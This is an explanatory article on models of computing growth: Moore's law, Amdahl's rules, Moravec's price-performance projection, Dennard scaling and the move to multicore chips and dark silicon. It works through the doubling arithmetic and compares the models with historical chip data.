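# Moore's law, Amdahl's rules and Moravec's projection as models of the growth of computing power

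## What is measured when computing power grows

Computing power is how much calculation a machine or collection of machines can do in a given time. It has grown roughly exponentially since the middle of the twentieth century, and three models describe parts of that growth. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, modelled the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component, and saw that number double at a steady rate. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, modelled what limits a whole machine: how much a task can gain from extra processors, and how much memory a processor of a given speed needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, modelled the computing speed that $1,000 buys, followed it across the twentieth century and compared it with an estimate of what the human brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec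 predicted that cheap machines would have hardware to match the brain in the 2020s.

The models describe different quantities, but people often confuse them because they call almost any steady improvement in computers "Moore's law". One person can say that Moore's law is over and another that computing power is growing as fast as ever, and both can be right if the first means transistors on a chip and the second means all the chips in the world. Distinguishing such claims requires a few units and some simple arithmetic.

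### Parts and units

A transistor is a very small electrical switch in which a voltage at one contact controls whether current flows between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many transistors and the wires between them built onto it. Moore's "components" also include resistors and capacitors, but nearly all the components on a modern chip are transistors, so people use the two counts more or less interchangeably.

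A processor is the circuit that carries out instructions, such as adding two numbers. Memory holds the instructions and the data. Engineers measure memory in bytes. A byte is eight bits, and a bit is a 0 or a 1. Even a fast processor is idle while it waits for data from memory. Most processor chips now hold several processors, called cores.

Two units of computing speed matter here. The older one, which Moravec used, is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. It is a rough measure, since one design may need three instructions for a job that another does in one. The other is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of work, not a speed, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does 8.64 × 10^19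 FLOP. The cost of training an AI model depends on the total amount of work, while a comparison between a computer and a brain concerns speed.

An accelerator is a chip built to do many similar calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images and AI developers now use to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI accelerators by late 2025.

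An accelerator has several FLOP/s ratings because its speed depends on the number format it uses. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and AI developers have found that their models still work with quite low precision, so the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations a chip can do each second. A growth rate in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the reader knows which format it is based on.

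### Doubling times and yearly rates

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its size at time t is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting size and T is the doubling time. On a graph whose vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies by the same factor, this makes a straight line. The growth factor for one year is 2^(12/T), with T in months. A doubling time of 24 months therefore means growth of about 1.41 times a year, and 18 months means about 1.59 times. To go the other way, from a yearly factor g to a doubling time in months, one computes 12 · ln 2 / ln g. Growth of 2.5 times a year works out at a doubling in about nine months.

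A factor of a million is 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.52 times | about 10,300 times | 15 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1,024 times | 20 years |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 102 times | 30 years |
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times | 40 years |
| 30 months | 1.32 times | 16 times | 50 years |

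Small differences in T produce large differences in long-range forecasts. Two forecasters who start from the same machine but assume doubling times of 18 and 24 months will differ by a factor of 32 after thirty years. The formula also doesn't explain what causes the growth. It assumes that T is constant, but whether T stays constant depends on engineering and money, which the formula leaves out.

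### Five quantities under one name

In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2017), Denning and Lewis use "Moore's law" only for the doubling of components on a chip, and "exponential growth" for every other measure that makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The distinction is useful because at least five different quantities are called "Moore's law".

Moore plotted the number of components per chip. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, that number has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, but it does not in itself matter to people who use computers. They care about speed and cost, which have tended to follow similar curves.

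The "18 months" often quoted as Moore's law refers to the speed of a single processor. According to Denning and Lewis, Moore's Intel colleague David House gave that figure for chip speed, while Moore held to 24 months for the number of components. Speed could grow faster than the component count because smaller circuits also switched faster. Our World in Data gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computational capacity of computers between 1975 and 2009. For accelerators, the measured growth rate depends on the number format. Epoch AI finds that performance in a fixed 16-bit format grows 36% a year, doubling in 2.3 years, with further gains from formats and circuits designed for AI. Its overview of AI chips finds that machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months. Chips can therefore appear either to have kept House's pace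 or to have fallen well behind it, depending on which figure is used.

Moravec's projection concerns operations per dollar, or price-performance, which can rise even as chips get more expensive. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 accelerator costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. The general rate of improvement is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or 32% growth a year. For the chips that customers actually bought, it estimates 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling in about 21 months. The second estimate counts "bit-operations", which give more weight to operations on wider numbers.

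Any measure that includes price also depends on the seller's margin. The average dollar buys less computing than it would if spent on the best chip on sale, because most of the spending goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, operations per dollar would jump without any change in the transistors.

Energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, determines how much computing a given power supply can support. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same number. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years and puts Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. The group's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but pairs it with a doubling time of 2.7 years. These cannot both be right, because doubling in 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year.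 Over a decade, the higher rate gives a factor of 29 and the lower rate a factor of 13. In the overview's example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years, between the other two.

All of these rates are slower than the historical one. Denning and Lewis reproduce data that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey gathered on computers from 1946 to 2009, in which computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. The machines differ too much for a strict comparison, but AI hardware does not seem to be gaining efficiency that quickly.

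The world's total installed computing power depends on both how many chips are built and how good each one is. The capacity manufacturers add and the capacity that already exists are easy to confuse, but they can grow at different rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) measures additions. The computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measures the whole stock, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The doubling times in the titles are for different quantities over different periods, and the longer period includes the surge of 2023, so the difference between them is neither a contradiction nor evidence of a slowdown. Both papers count only AI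 chips, leaving out phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

Total computing power needs separate treatment because it grows with the number of chips sold as well as the speed of each chip. If the computing power sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and each chip gets 1.6 times faster, the number of chips sold must grow by a factor of a little under 1.6. On those figures, better chips and more chips contribute about equally. Growth in the number of chips has nothing to do with Moore's law and could continue for a time even if chips stopped improving, but it is limited by money, factories and electricity.

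### Chips, systems and adoption

The main argument of Denning and Lewis is about how the five quantities depend on one another. They distinguish three levels: the chip, to which Moore's law proper applies; the system, which is the complete computer with its memory, connections, cooling and software; and the community of people who adopt the machines and pay for the next ones. A faster chip is wasted in a system that cannot supply it with data, and a faster system goes unsold if nobody has a use for it. All three levels therefore have to grow exponentially, or the slowest becomes the bottleneck.

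Supercomputer speed has grown faster than the number of components on a chip. The fastest machines sped up by a factor of about 10^12 between 1965 and 2015, doubling roughly every 1.3 years. At Moore's early rate of one doubling a year until 1975 and one every two years after that, the number of components would have doubled 30 times, a factor of about a billion. The remaining factor of a thousand came mostly from faster switching and from putting many more processors into one machine.

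Denning and Lewis also model growth at the level of adoption. Let n be the number of people who have taken up a technology, each of whom wins over others at a rate a. Then dn/dt = a·n, and n grows exponentially, as e^(at). But in a population of finite size N, fewer people are left to persuade as adoption spreads. The equation becomes dn/dt = a·n·(1 − n/N), whose solution is an S-shaped curve that climbs exponentially at first and then flattens. The two curves are almost identical while n is small, so even a long straight line on a logarithmic plot, which is what the doubling formula predicts, does not show how close growth is to its limit. Denning and Lewis think that the industry avoids this limit by moving to a new technology as each old one flattens. Past moves support their view but do not guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time.

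### Two meanings of Amdahl's name

Amdahl's rules concern the whole computer system, and the terms for them are inconsistent. "Amdahl's constant" has no settled definition. Engineers have used Amdahl's name for two largely unrelated ideas, a limit on parallel speedup and a ratio of memory to speed.

One of Amdahl's rules limits how much adding processors can shorten a task's running time. If a tenth of the running time on one processor goes to steps that cannot be divided among several, no number of processors will make the task run more than ten times faster. The other rule gives the ratio of memory to speed in a well-balanced computer, about one megabyte for each MIPS, or one byte for each instruction per second.

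*Petascale Computational Systems* (Bell, Gray and Szalay, 2005) lists both as "Amdahl's laws", along with two more rules about input and output, the traffic between a processor and its disks or network. Under one of these rules, a system needs one bit of input and output per second for every instruction per second. *Hadoop in Low-Power Processors* (2014), a study of data processing on small, low-power servers, calls this ratio the "Amdahl number" and cites it as "Amdahl's law". In a discussion on the Usenet network that Gruen (1994) replied to, a reader quoted the memory and input/output ratios from a textbook as the "Amdahl-Case law" and, having failed to find their origin, asked where they came from.

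The memory ratio was never constant either. In *Amdahl's Rule*, another Usenet message, Flynn (1991) reports a telephone call in which Amdahl explained that the price of memory for an early IBM machine, the 709, had influenced the figure of one megabyte per MIPS. Amdahl found two megabytes more reasonable for its successor, the 7090.

Below, "Amdahl's law" means the limit on speedup, and the "serial fraction" is the share of running time that cannot be split among processors. "Amdahl's constant", which is not a standard term, means the memory ratio of about one byte for each instruction per second.

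## Moore's law and the falling cost of components

In the early 1960s many electronics engineers did not want integrated circuits. Moore (2003) recalled in *Keynote Transcript* that circuit designers preferred to buy separate transistors and do the designing themselves, and that reliability engineers complained they could not get at the individual transistors to test them. Moore was then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made both transistors and integrated circuits. When *Electronics* magazine asked him for a ten-year forecast, Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting many components on one chip would become the cheapest way to make electronics, and the doubling now known as Moore's law came out of this argument.

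### The cheapest number of components

Manufacturers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer up and seal each chip in a package with metal contacts. In 1965 the package cost far more than the silicon inside it, so a chip with ten components cost about as much as a chip with one, or about a tenth as much per component.

Defects limit this saving, because a flaw in the silicon can ruin a component, and one bad component usually makes the whole chip useless. As the number of components per chip rises, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls, and past a certain point the manufacturer loses more on bad chips than it saves on packages. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve as components are added. In 1965, Moore put the bottom of the curve at 50 components.

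A simple model, which is not in Moore's article, gives the same shape. Suppose that a chip costs C to make whether or not it works, and that there is on average one fatal defect for every m components. If defects fall at random, a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m), and each component on a working chip costs

c(n) = C · e^(n/m) / n

which is lowest when n = m. With m = 50, a component costs 0.12C on a chip of 10 components, 0.05C on a chip of 50 and 0.13C on a chip of 150. If engineers halve the defect rate, m doubles. The cheapest number of components then doubles too, and the cost of each one halves.

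Moore's estimates moved in the same direction. He later estimated that the cost per component in 1962 was lowest at about ten components per chip. In 1965 he expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The model predicts a twentieth, which overestimates the fall, presumably because the model ignores the extra silicon and processing that a bigger chip needs.

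The forecast depended on yields continuing to improve. Moore saw no physical barrier to this, nothing like the thermodynamic limits on the yield of many chemical reactions. Better yields needed only engineering effort, and manufacturers would make that effort when it was profitable.

### From 64 components to 65,000

Moore had very little data. He drew his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. The first was the planar transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, which counts as one component, or 2^0. The circuits of 1965 had 50 to 60 components, close to 2^6, or 64. That is six doublings in six years, and another ten years at the same rate gives

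2^6 × 2^10 = 2^16 = 65,536

which Moore rounded to 65,000 components by 1975.

The forecast was for the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, whereas the points on the graph were the most complex chips of their time. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that the difference seemed unimportant because the cost per component rises so steeply beyond that number that the most complex chip on sale would never be far past it.

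Moore also checked that 65,000 components would fit on a chip. Fairchild's process could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so the chip would need about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across. The forecast therefore did not require smaller transistors, as long as manufacturers could cut defects and stop wasting space on the connections. Moore was less certain that anyone would want such chips. Manufacturers have to spread the cost of designing a very large circuit over many copies, and he acknowledged that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller chips.

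The most complex chip on Moore's 1975 graph was a memory with 16,384 bits and, by his count, about 32,000 components, half the number forecast. After ten years the industry was one doubling short, so the average doubling time had been a little over 13 months instead of 12.

This is a very good result for a line through five points, but the fit looks better than it should because Moore chose which chips to plot. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, notes that the 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product of those years had come close to the limit of what was possible. Factories had improved faster than designers could find uses for them. The line therefore follows the upper limit of what manufacturers could sell, and a graph of typical chips would have been much less regular.

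### Why the doubling slowed in 1975

Ten years after his first forecast, Moore (1975) asked in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* where the growth had come from. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 implies growth of about 65,000-fold, and he divided this total by the two contributions he could measure. The last column below converts each factor into doublings, which can be added instead of multiplied.

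| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Chips could grow because manufacturers had reduced the number of defects per unit of area. Finer lines count twice, once for each direction on the surface, so lines half as wide allow four times as many components. Between 1961 and 1975 line widths fell from about 25 micrometres to 5. (A micrometre, or micron, is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

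Cleverness is the factor left after dividing by the other two. It includes better ways to insulate neighbouring components from each other and the move to MOS transistors, which pack more tightly. Early chips also had a lot of empty area, which designers gradually filled.

Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out because a chip has only so much empty area to fill. The 16,384-bit memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes packets of charge from one storage cell to the next and so needs no separate contact to each cell. Its cells already sat side by side with almost no space between them, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from clever design. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow down, since defects were not a fundamental barrier and line widths were still far from any atomic limit.

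Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore gave the new rate as a doubling every two years.

Moore's 1975 forecast put the lengthening of the doubling time too late, at about 1980. He knew that Intel, where he worked, was developing CCD memories of 64K and 256K bits, which would have kept the number of components doubling at the old rate for a while. Engineers then discovered that the materials in chip packages gave off alpha particles, which could release enough charge in the silicon to wipe out a stored bit. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and the bigger CCD memories never went on sale. The doubling time lengthened at once. Anyone who relied on the 1975 forecast could have overestimated the number of components on a 1980 chip by a factor of up to 2^2.5, or nearly six.

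Twenty years later, Moore concluded that he should have trusted his own calculation, which fitted the later data better than either the delay or the rounded figure of two years. Line widths had shrunk at almost the same exponential rate for 35 years, while chip area had grown slightly more slowly than before.

### The 18-month version

David House's figure of 18 months was for processor speed, which also rose because transistors switched faster, an effect now known as Dennard scaling. In the 2003 talk, Moore denied ever saying 18 months.

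The 18-month figure was slightly optimistic even for speed. Moore plotted the performance of Intel's processors from 1971 onwards and found growth of about 50% a year, which means doubling about every 20 months. The mistaken attribution still spread. *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page from about 2003, attributes the 18-month figure to the 1965 article and treats processing power and the number of transistors as the same thing.

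### The law against real chips

Transistor counts for four chips are enough for a rough check. The same government page gives about 2,000 for Intel's first processor, from 1971. The Computer History Museum gives nearly 5 million for an Intel Pentium in 1995, and the museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* gives 30 billion for the largest chips of 2017. Nvidia's B200 accelerator, from 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon joined in one package, so the comparable figure for a single chip is 104 billion.

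| Chip | Year | Transistors | Doubling time since previous row | Doubling time since 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's first processor | 1971 | 2,000 | | |
| Intel Pentium | 1995 | 5 million | 25.5 months | 25.5 months |
| Largest chips of the year | 2017 | 30 billion | 21 months | 23 months |
| Nvidia B200, one of two pieces | 2024 | 104 billion | 47 months | 25 months |

Over 53 years, the average doubling time is within a month of Moore's 1975 figure. The doubling times for individual intervals are much less reliable because the chips are of different kinds, and the choice of chips matters more over shorter intervals. Counting the B200 as one chip, for example, changes the last doubling time from 47 months to 30. The table therefore can't establish a slowdown, though there is other evidence of one.

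For his statistical test, Mollick plotted 43 chips, all of them memory chips, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. He also gives the growth as 31% a year, which matches only if that is a continuous rate. Compounded once a year, it would double the density in 31 months. Chip area also grew, so the number of transistors per chip must have risen faster than the density.

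### Why the trend held

Components have become cheaper mainly because of the way manufacturers print chips. In optical lithography, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, and etch away the material that the layer no longer protects. One exposure prints every component in its field at once, so the cost of the exposure hardly depends on the number of components. If engineers can make the pattern finer, they can fit more components in the field at almost no extra cost.

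Experts have repeatedly predicted the end of optical lithography. In 1975 Moore was already looking to electron beams and X-rays. According to Mollick, the industry expected optical printing to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements. Moore admitted that he had once thought the limit was one micron, and later a quarter of a micron. In 1995 he could not see conventional optics going below 0.18 microns, yet by 2003 factories were mass-producing chips of the 90-nanometre (0.09-micron) generation using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Manufacturers have since moved to extreme ultraviolet light, which has less than a tenth of that wavelength. *FAB Expectations*, an article from the optics society SPIE, repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. It also explains that nothing else took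 over because no rival could print such fine patterns, align one layer with the next so accurately, and process enough wafers an hour to keep the cost down.

Practice mattered too. In 1959 a Fairchild wafer held about 200 transistors, and in a good batch about a tenth of them worked. Manufacturers raised such yields by making chips in quantity and tracing the faults. Economists describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles:

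p = p₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, p₁ is the price of the first one and b measures how quickly producers learn. If output grows exponentially, the price falls exponentially over time, so a relationship between price and cumulative production looks like one between price and time. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) proposed restating Moore's law as a learning curve.

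Figures from Moore's 2003 talk allow a rough estimate of b. Over about 35 years, the number of transistors sold per year rose some 300 million times, which is 28 doublings. The average price fell from about a dollar to two ten-millionths of a dollar, which is 22 halvings, or one every 19 months. The price therefore fell about 42% each time the number sold per year doubled, which makes b about 0.8. This does not prove that learning caused the fall, because lower prices also increased sales. But if the learning account is right, progress per year should slow when sales growth slows, even if engineers learn as much from each doubling as before.

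The trend continued partly because lower prices increased sales. Robert Noyce, another of Fairchild's founders, overcame the early resistance to integrated circuits by selling them for less than customers would pay for the separate parts, and for less than Fairchild spent on making them. He bet that low prices would create a market, and they did. The revenue paid for the next generation of chips. Companies kept up this spending in recessions because the prices of old products never recovered enough to restore their profits, and only new products could.

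### Did the forecast make itself true?

The usual explanation for why Moore's law held for so long is that companies believed the forecast and planned for it, which made it come true. The forecast could have this effect because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools, all from different suppliers. These suppliers benefit from a shared date, since one that is ready two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else.

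From the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published a roadmap with dates and the line widths that manufacturers should reach in each generation. The version that Moore discussed in 1995 ran to 2010. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates deliberately promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps because Intel could not keep pace with the law unless other companies developed the equipment, and that the roadmaps also helped Intel against its competitors.

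The early history fits the self-fulfilling account much less well. The first forecast nearly came true between 1965 and 1975, before the law had a name, and Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 version either. Moore may have been modest about his influence, but the CCD episode also fits the account poorly. Moore was running the company that was supposed to make the chips, and his forecast still failed because of stray alpha particles.

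Moore noted in 2003 that the industry's roadmap typically allowed three years for each generation, but that manufacturers had recently been taking two. Competition can explain this, since a company that knows its rivals' schedule has a reason to beat it. If so, the roadmap set a minimum pace rather than a target that everyone hit.

Mollick objects that "Moore's law" has been several laws in succession. It began as a claim about the cheapest chip, became one about the most complex chip, then about memory, and later included processor speed. After 1975 the definition was loose enough for people to adopt whatever rate the industry achieved. This is a good reason to distrust claims that the law has never failed. But the growth itself does not depend on how the law is defined, since the number of transistors per chip rose about 50-million-fold between 1971 and 2024.

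The self-fulfilling account therefore works best as an explanation of the timing of progress from about the 1990s. Roadmaps helped hundreds of companies coordinate and probably made progress steadier. This coordination worked only because smaller components were possible and worth paying for.

### Rock's law and the cost of factories

Companies must also be able to afford to follow a shared schedule. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, states that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 1995, Moore was more worried about rising costs than about most of the technical problems. A typical piece of production equipment had cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Factories then under construction would cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion factory to start by 1998.

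Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips each year, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, and the number of transistors per chip doubles every two. After four years, a factory costs twice as much and makes four times as many transistors, so the factory cost per transistor has halved. If the price of a factory had stayed the same, the factory cost per transistor would have fallen to a quarter.

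The difficulty is how much a company has to spend before it sells any chips. Moore extrapolated the industry's revenue and found that it would reach 1% of world output by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He thought a share much above 1% was unlikely, and concluded that money would come to determine the pace of technical progress. Revenue growth did slow. SPIE's 2008 article puts revenue at about $250 billion a year, well under 1% of world output.

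Growth in factory costs also slowed. Samsung planned a $14 billion plant in 2015. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The cost per factory had doubled roughly every nine years since Moore's $3 billion factory of 1998, before adjusting for inflation. At Rock's rate, each factory would have cost about $270 billion.

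## Why smaller transistors made faster computers until about 2005

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but doubling the number of transistors does not necessarily make a chip faster and could make it much hotter. In the 1965 article, Moore remarked that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area, but he did not derive this, as engineers at IBM later did. Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM organised a small group in 1970 to take advantage of expected advances in lithography. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rules that engineers now call Dennard scaling.

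### Shrinking everything by the same factor

In a MOS transistor, current flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. A third contact, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator and controls the current. The transistor turns on when the gate voltage rises above the threshold voltage.

Shortening only the channel lets the drain interfere with the gate's control of the current. To avoid this, Dennard and colleagues divided the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the fields inside the transistor stay the same and it behaves like a scale model of the larger one.

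To pass on a signal, a transistor has to charge the next gate and the wire leading to it. The charge needed per volt is the capacitance, C, which is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. It therefore changes by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k. The current I also falls by a factor of k, which gives

delay = C · V / I, which changes by (1/k) · (1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k

power = V · I, which changes by (1/k) · (1/k) = 1/k²

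Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. Since each uses 1/k² of the power, the heat per unit area stays the same.

*The Future of Computing Performance* (Fuller and Millett, 2011), a US National Research Council report, gives k as about 1.4 for a typical generation of chips.

| Quantity | Factor of change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
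| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 1 |

The new chip has about twice as many transistors, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so the chip can do 2.7 times as much switching for the same power. If a generation lasts two years, switching capacity doubles about every 16 months, which is close to House's figure of 18 months for processor speed.

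The IBM group tested the rules on single transistors with k = 5. They shortened the channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and thinned the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. When they plotted the small transistor's current and voltage on scales reduced fivefold, the curves nearly matched those of the large one. The threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five, as predicted. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

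Wires scale less well than transistors. A wire's cross-section shrinks by k² but its length only by k, so its resistance rises by k. The higher resistance cancels the benefit of the lower capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross the smaller wire as the original. Wires therefore become slower relative to the transistors they connect.

### Clock speeds up to 2004

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Intel's 386 ran at 16 MHz (16 million steps per second) in 1985. By the end of 2004, Intel's Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion steps per second). Clock speed had increased nearly 240 times, doubling every 29 months on average.

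Dennard scaling explains only part of this. With k = 1.4 every two years, switching speed doubles about every four years. Designers got much of the rest from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into short stages, as on an assembly line, so less has to happen in each clock step. According to Fuller and Millett, a clock step lasted 60 to 90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. (A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation.) Designers also found ways to complete more instructions per step. Altogether, the performance of single processors on standard test programs grew by more than 50% a year, or about a hundredfold per decade.

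These extra gains used power that the scaling rules did not allow for, because the clock was speeding up more than the transistors were. Voltage also fell too slowly. Manufacturers kept it at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to suit the rest of the system. Over the longer run, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found that voltage had fallen roughly with the square root of channel length, so when the channel shrank to a quarter of its length, the voltage only halved instead of also falling to a quarter.

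In the early 1980s, 7 watts was a lot of power for a processor. By the 2000s, the hottest processors used about 130 watts, which Fuller and Millett considered the physical limit of air cooling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. The gate works by raising an energy barrier in the channel, but heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The leakage current is proportional to

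e^(−q · V_th / (α · k_B · T))

where V_th is the threshold voltage, q is the charge of an electron, T is the temperature in kelvins, and α, usually about 1.3, describes how well the gate controls the barrier. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, has nothing to do with the scaling factor k. At 100 °C, a plausible temperature for a busy chip, the formula gives roughly ten times more leakage for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Making the transistor smaller does not change this.

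When threshold voltages were about 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. Three generations of scaling at k = 1.4 would bring the threshold down to about 290 millivolts and increase the leakage per transistor about 100,000 times. Lowering only the supply voltage would slow the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

The limit came with the 90-nanometre generation, when supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006 that lowering both voltages further would increase total power for the same performance. The insulator had also become so thin that current was tunnelling through it, and they expected no further thinning without a new material.

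If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the heat per unit area depends on the number of transistors, their capacitance and the clock speed:

k² · (1/k) · k = k²

With k = 1.4, heat per unit area doubles every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by a factor of k, or 40%. Designers could therefore no longer raise the clock speed as they shrank the transistors.

Intel's Core i7-965 of 2008 ran at 3.2 GHz, slower than the Pentium 4 of 2004. IBM's POWER6 reached 4.7 GHz, but Fuller and Millett suspected it was an exception. The fastest processors now run at about 6 GHz. If clock speeds had kept doubling every 29 months after 2004, they would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2024.

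The industry had reason to expect these problems, because Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that leakage does not scale like the other quantities. According to the formula, dividing the temperature by k would fix this, but their own fivefold reduction would have required running the chip at about 60 kelvins (−213 °C), and the cold would have disrupted the other scaling rules. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, also cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that discussed the "nonscalability of the threshold voltage" in guidelines for the years up to 2004. Nobody knew whether engineers would find a way round the problem. Changing the material is not enough, since a transistor made of graphene or carbon nanotubes has the same leakage problem if it also works by raising and lowering an energy barrier.

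The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would have melted. This is true of chips whose transistors all switch as fast as they can. But transistor counts kept rising after 2005, so designers must have found other uses for the extra transistors.

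### Several processors on one chip

One use for the extra transistors was to put several processors, or cores, on a chip. Making a single processor bigger had become an inefficient way to use them. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb among Intel engineers, doubling a processor's transistors raised its performance by only about 50%. Two separate processors can do twice the work of one if the work can be divided between them.

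Simpler processors also use less energy per instruction. Fuller and Millett compare the Pentium 4 with Intel's much older 486 as if Intel had made both with the same manufacturing technology. The Pentium 4 is about 6 times faster but uses 23 times the power. Six 486s would therefore match its total output for about a quarter of the power, as long as all six were in use. In *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues date the industry's move to multicore chips to 2004.

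But adding cores does not stop the heat per unit area from rising. At a fixed voltage and k = 1.4, a new chip run at the full speed of its transistors can use only half its area for the same power as before. If the clock speed stays the same, it can use about 71%. The rest is dark silicon, which *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines as the fraction of a chip that must be off at all times because of power limits.

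### How much silicon would go dark

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to calculate how far multicore chips could go. They combined three models:

- For transistors, they used two forecasts of speed and power down to the 8-nanometre generation: the industry's roadmap, and a more conservative forecast by Shekhar Borkar.
- For single cores, they collected data on 152 real processors and worked out the least power and area that a core of a given performance needs.
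- For whole chips, they estimated how fast 12 parallel test programs would run on various arrangements of cores, both like ordinary processors and like GPUs.

They then added cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or until more cores stopped helping. They took the area and power limits from a four-core Intel chip of the time, with 125 watts and 111 square millimetres for the cores. They counted any core area left over as dark.

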